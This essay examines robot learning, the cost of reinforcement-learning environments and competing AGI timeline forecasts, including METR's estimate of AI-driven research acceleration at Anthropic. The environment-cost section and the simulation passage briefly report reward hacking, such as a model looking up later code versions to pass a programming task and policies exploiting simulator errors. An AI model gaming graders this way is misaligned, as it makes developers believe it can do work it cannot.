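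The robots gained a great deal from the mixture. Physical Intelligence found a similar benefit from variety when it removed parts of the training data for an earlier model, π0.5. Without data from other kinds of robot, the share of instructions the robot followed correctly fell from 86% to 74%. Removing the web data left this figure unchanged and lowered task success only from 83% to 82%. However, these tests used familiar kinds of objects, which a robot can handle with little general knowledge.

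Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released vision-language model whose pretraining included both first-person video and recordings of remotely operated robots. He says this lets it control robots in basic tasks without further training. Astra also learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people. We can't tell from these results whether the robot data helped with the games, because Astra also had a vast amount of other training. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the robot data.

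### Whether general agents need bodies

Some researchers have long argued that general intelligence has to grow out of physical experience. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that an intelligent system's internal representations must be grounded in the physical world. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could perceive and move well, but only a short time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that perception and movement were the hard part, and that the rest would be fairly simple once those were in place.

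On this view, a planner that knows the world only through text has learned how people describe consequences but has never caused any. Those descriptions leave out what everybody takes for granted, such as how hard to grip an egg. LeCun makes the related argument that the senses provide far more information than text or rewards.

AI has developed in the opposite order from the one Brooks expected. Language models can prove difficult theorems and repair software, while robots still struggle to use a dustpan. His argument explains why physical tasks like this are hard, but it doesn't show that an agent has to master them before it can plan a budget. Programmers can also give a model's actions consequences without giving it a body, for example by testing its code, which passes or fails whether or not the model can feel anything.

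A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. An agent that plans physical work probably needs some experience of it, either its own or recorded. A language model may correctly list every step of making a bed but fail to account for a particular robot being unable to reach the far corner. SayCan needed learned values for this reason. This supports embodiment for household planners but has little bearing on an agent that runs an online shop.

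### Robots on the language-model path

Vedder, who worked on π0.7, expects advances in robotics to follow those in language models. In his account, language models learned first by imitating web text, then by imitating text that people had selected or written for training, and then by reinforcement learning. He places robots somewhere between the first two stages, and says the field has plenty of scientific knowledge but too little data.

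He thinks imitation won't be enough because it leaves language models with two faults that robots are likely to share. A model trained to predict text does better by guessing confidently than by expressing uncertainty. It also only observes, so it doesn't have to learn which events cause others. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code reduced both problems, he argues, because a model that acts on false information gets a wrong answer and a low reward. For robots, the equivalent would be to build a simulation from a real scene, practise there by reinforcement learning, and return to the real world.

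Gemini Robotics 2.5 trained with simulations built from recorded scenes, and π\*0.6 began by imitating people and then improved through practice. The weak point of training in simulation is the simulator's accuracy. Walking works well in simulation because a hard floor is fairly easy to model, but a duvet that bunches up under a robot's fingers is much harder. A policy can learn to exploit a simulator's errors, just as it can exploit a learned model's. Physical Intelligence avoided this problem by practising on real robots, which required collecting much more real-world data.

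If Vedder is right, we will learn more about future robots from results on language models than about software agents from results on robots. Robots would also share language models' limits. Reinforcement learning improved language models most where a program could check the answer. A simulator can check whether all the toys are in the basket, but not whether the family wanted the half-built castle on the carpet left alone.

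## What the evidence implies for forecasts of AGI

If robots are likely to follow language models, the larger forecasting question is how soon language models will manage work that nobody has specified for them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. If training on tasks that a grader can check improves planning in general, or if developers can cheaply build graders for everything else, then fast progress in mathematics and code suggests fast progress in other work too. But if every kind of work needs its own environment and grader, the pace of building them limits how soon AGI can arrive.

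Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks to manage tasks of several months too. Many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon rest on this premise. The transfer studies support it a little, since practice at office work improved a large model's programming. But the premise is about the length of tasks, and a model that can work for months towards a clear goal may still do badly when the goal is vague.

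### What an environment costs

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell them training environments. A typical environment is a copy of a website such as Airbnb. Each task in it has an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a grader that checks the answer. A simple website copy costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each.

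Suppose there were 10,000 kinds of office work, and each needed one $20,000 environment and 100 tasks at $1,000 each. The total would be $1.2 billion. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year, and OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 is about $19 billion, so the companies could afford it. If there were a million kinds of work, the total would be $120 billion. The cost therefore depends mostly on how much training on one kind of work improves performance on others.

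Quality is harder to buy. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, such as a model finding the answer to a programming task by looking up later versions of the code. One founder said making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. Experts are fairly easy to find, but somebody has to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't using a language model to do it.

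The tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard. Several buyers wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time before training. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including a success. Without any successes the model learns nothing, so developers can't start with year-long projects. One founder thought mathematics tasks, which are among the easiest to produce, transferred less well than others.

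AI systems could remove the labour shortage by building the environments themselves, but they aren't yet reliable at it. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 29% of such assignments, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Even a perfect programmer would need to know what to reward, and that is most of the difficulty for a household.

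### The case for long timelines

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, treats this industry as evidence that AGI isn't close. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in training them to use Excel and web browsers beforehand, and that if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. He defines AGI roughly as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely.

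Dwarkesh describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Dwarkesh thinks this reply misses why people are useful. A new employee learns one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then the next small task, from a few corrections, but nobody would build a separate training pipeline for each.

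The example is more convincing than the inference from what companies buy. Dwarkesh grants that it can be more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it. A company that expected AGI in two years would still want to sell spreadsheet skills in the meantime. He put human-level *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, another five to ten years away. He may no longer hold that view, since Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* includes him among the people who revised their forecasts in November 2026.

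Nathan Lambert, who described objective mismatch, raises a different doubt in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a mid-2025 post on his newsletter Interconnects. He notes that models were then writing 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in training, while the long tasks people hoped to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million. With one reward at the end, it is hard to work out which tokens helped, and training can more easily raise the score in ways that nobody notices. Nor can a model attempt a week-long laboratory experiment thousands of times, as it can a mathematics problem.

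Lambert suspected that OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes long reports from web searches, was trained on parts of the job and relied on prompting to combine them. He also gave a reason to doubt his own pessimism. Researchers had once expected that training models in mathematics and code would require grading every intermediate step, but rewarding only the result worked better. Agents have since completed far longer jobs than those of 2025. If they do so by combining skills learned on shorter tasks, he may be right about the training, but developers would have less need to train on very long tasks.

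Other sceptics think AGI requires solving several open research problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. *Hierarchical planning* means handling tasks nested inside tasks. For example, making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. On the strongest version of this view, language models have made no progress on any of these problems.

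That claim is now too strong. A robot model can divide "clean the kitchen" into steps, Dreamer 4 learned a lot from video without action labels, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Still, no one has shown that any of these systems can learn a job over a year and keep what it learned. The sceptics are also right that we can't predict from a rising benchmark score when somebody will solve a research problem that the benchmark doesn't test.

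### Better environments and the existing trend

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that replacing poor environments with good ones was unlikely to cause the sudden jump in ability that some people expected in 2025, because companies had been improving their environments all along and the trend already included those improvements. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which seems enormous to the people working on it. Moving staff to environments also takes them away from other work that was probably almost as useful.

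The AI safety organisation projected from the trend that in about three years AI could complete half of the easily checked, self-contained tasks that take a professional a month. It expected AI to help build environments gradually, without a threshold at which the process would suddenly accelerate.

Progress at Anthropic has since exceeded the earlier trend. This counts against the wider expectation of a steady pace, but it doesn't refute the argument about environments, because the faster progress may have other causes. Redwood Research had allowed for the possibility that AI would speed up AI research.

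### The case for short timelines

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its AI timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

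Their main evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into a single index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

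METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original pace of 1 gives about 1.7, which is the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival of SAR |
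|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in *research taste*, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Run the full forecasting model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on the same recent period at Anthropic. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the pace of research only doubled. If their estimate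 is accurate, something other than their labour must limit the pace.

The index also measures the kind of work that suits reinforcement learning best. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's figure for the pace of development comes from scores on well-specified tests. A doubling of that figure is important, but we can't infer from it how much faster models are improving at work that has no clear measure of success.

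The forecasters' own record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and by July they had raised that figure to about 75%. Their August forecast barely differed from the previous one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also acknowledged that nobody knew what length of benchmark task would correspond to fully automated programming. By November, Lifland's median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Changing a forecast after surprising evidence is reasonable, but a forecast that moves three years in three months could easily move back.

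### Forecasts of different things

Other forecasters give much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047.

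| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | probably 2027 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | SAR | less than a 50% chance in 2027, "but not so far under" |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh, December 2025 | AGI | within a decade or two |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | beating strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | medians of 2047 and 2050, if this century |

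An early SAR is compatible with the panel's dates. AI research could be fully automated in 2027 while some other occupation took another 20 years, and one such occupation is enough to delay the panel's milestone. An early TED-AI is much harder to reconcile with those dates, because an AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would also beat strong professionals in nearly every office job. The panel answered before METR's report, so some members might now give earlier dates. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether an automated AI researcher could quickly master all other occupations.

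### Proofs, rewritten programs and ordinary research

AI systems have recently carried out very long plans. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. According to the conjecture, a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, calls it one of the field's two big open problems. The disproof passed the proof checker Lean. Nobody had specified the intermediate steps, so the system had to find useful subgoals itself. Together with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, this is strong evidence against the claim that AI can't plan hierarchically.

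But in both cases the goal was fully specified, a checker can find any invalid step in a formal proof, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Someone planning a family's move to another city can't make the move many times and keep the attempt that worked.

Program rewrites have a similar advantage, because the old program and its tests show what the new one has to do. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, for about $120,000 in AI costs. Despite their size, these jobs differ from deciding what a new product should do for its users.

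Results on everyday research are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but at only 25% of those to write code for running finished models.

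Ramez Naam thinks such data undermine forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which tend to use clearly defined tasks that a program can grade.

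The gap is large enough to matter, but the 80% threshold makes it look worse for some purposes. The same OpenAI agents complete nearly half of jobs about ten times that long, which is very useful when somebody can check the result. Researchers may also have delegated harder work as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower than it was. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate affect its figures.

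### What would count against each side

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of SAR will have been too early if Anthropic or OpenAI still needs people to supply its best research ideas at the end of 2027 and has not deliberately slowed down. A return to the old pace of benchmark progress would be an earlier warning. *METR Time Horizons* predicts such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing. A company that uses 1% of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold by reallocating another 9%, but one that already uses half can at most double it.

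A model that learned a particular laboratory's slides from a few corrections and remembered them the next month would be the main evidence against Dwarkesh's view. He also expects companies to spend trillions of dollars a year on AI once it can replace knowledge workers, so spending on that scale would suggest that he had underestimated AI. Naam's argument would fail if the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably began to catch up with the benchmarks. It would become stronger if benchmark scores kept rising fast while the work that companies were willing to delegate to AI hardly changed.

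Redwood Research also expects that by early 2027 AI will perhaps double the speed of research engineering at leading companies and succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day. OpenAI's 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours is still below that, though the tasks may not be comparable.

### Whether AI research needs open-ended planning

The forecasts with the shortest timelines depend on AI becoming good at AI research, not at vague work in general. Much of AI research has measurable results, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's prediction error or how fast code runs. If such targets are enough, reinforcement learning could automate AI research without first producing a planner that could handle vaguer work, such as running a household.

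People still choose most of the goals that AI systems pursue. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. High-level planning by agents remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at judging which goals to pursue.

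Interviews with OpenAI's researchers, though only a handful, suggest that AI may contribute ideas first where success is easy to measure. The researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that those working on pretraining said they had developed some ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent. Those working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. Pretraining has an unusually clear measure of success, which is how well the model predicts text.

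Research taste might be partly trainable in the same way. A developer could ask a model which of two experiments will work better, run both, and reward it for predicting correctly. This would be expensive for large experiments, but no one would have to write a rubric for good taste. This training wouldn't cover the choice of what to measure. A system that improved only its benchmark scores might produce successors that were better at little besides benchmarks.

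Dwarkesh considers it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give that ability to its successors. That doesn't seem to follow, since engineers design aircraft without being able to fly. A more serious difficulty is testing the discovery. An automated researcher can find out within hours whether a new method lowers prediction error, but finding out whether it produces a good housekeeper takes months, because the housekeeper has to run a house for that long before the family can judge its work.
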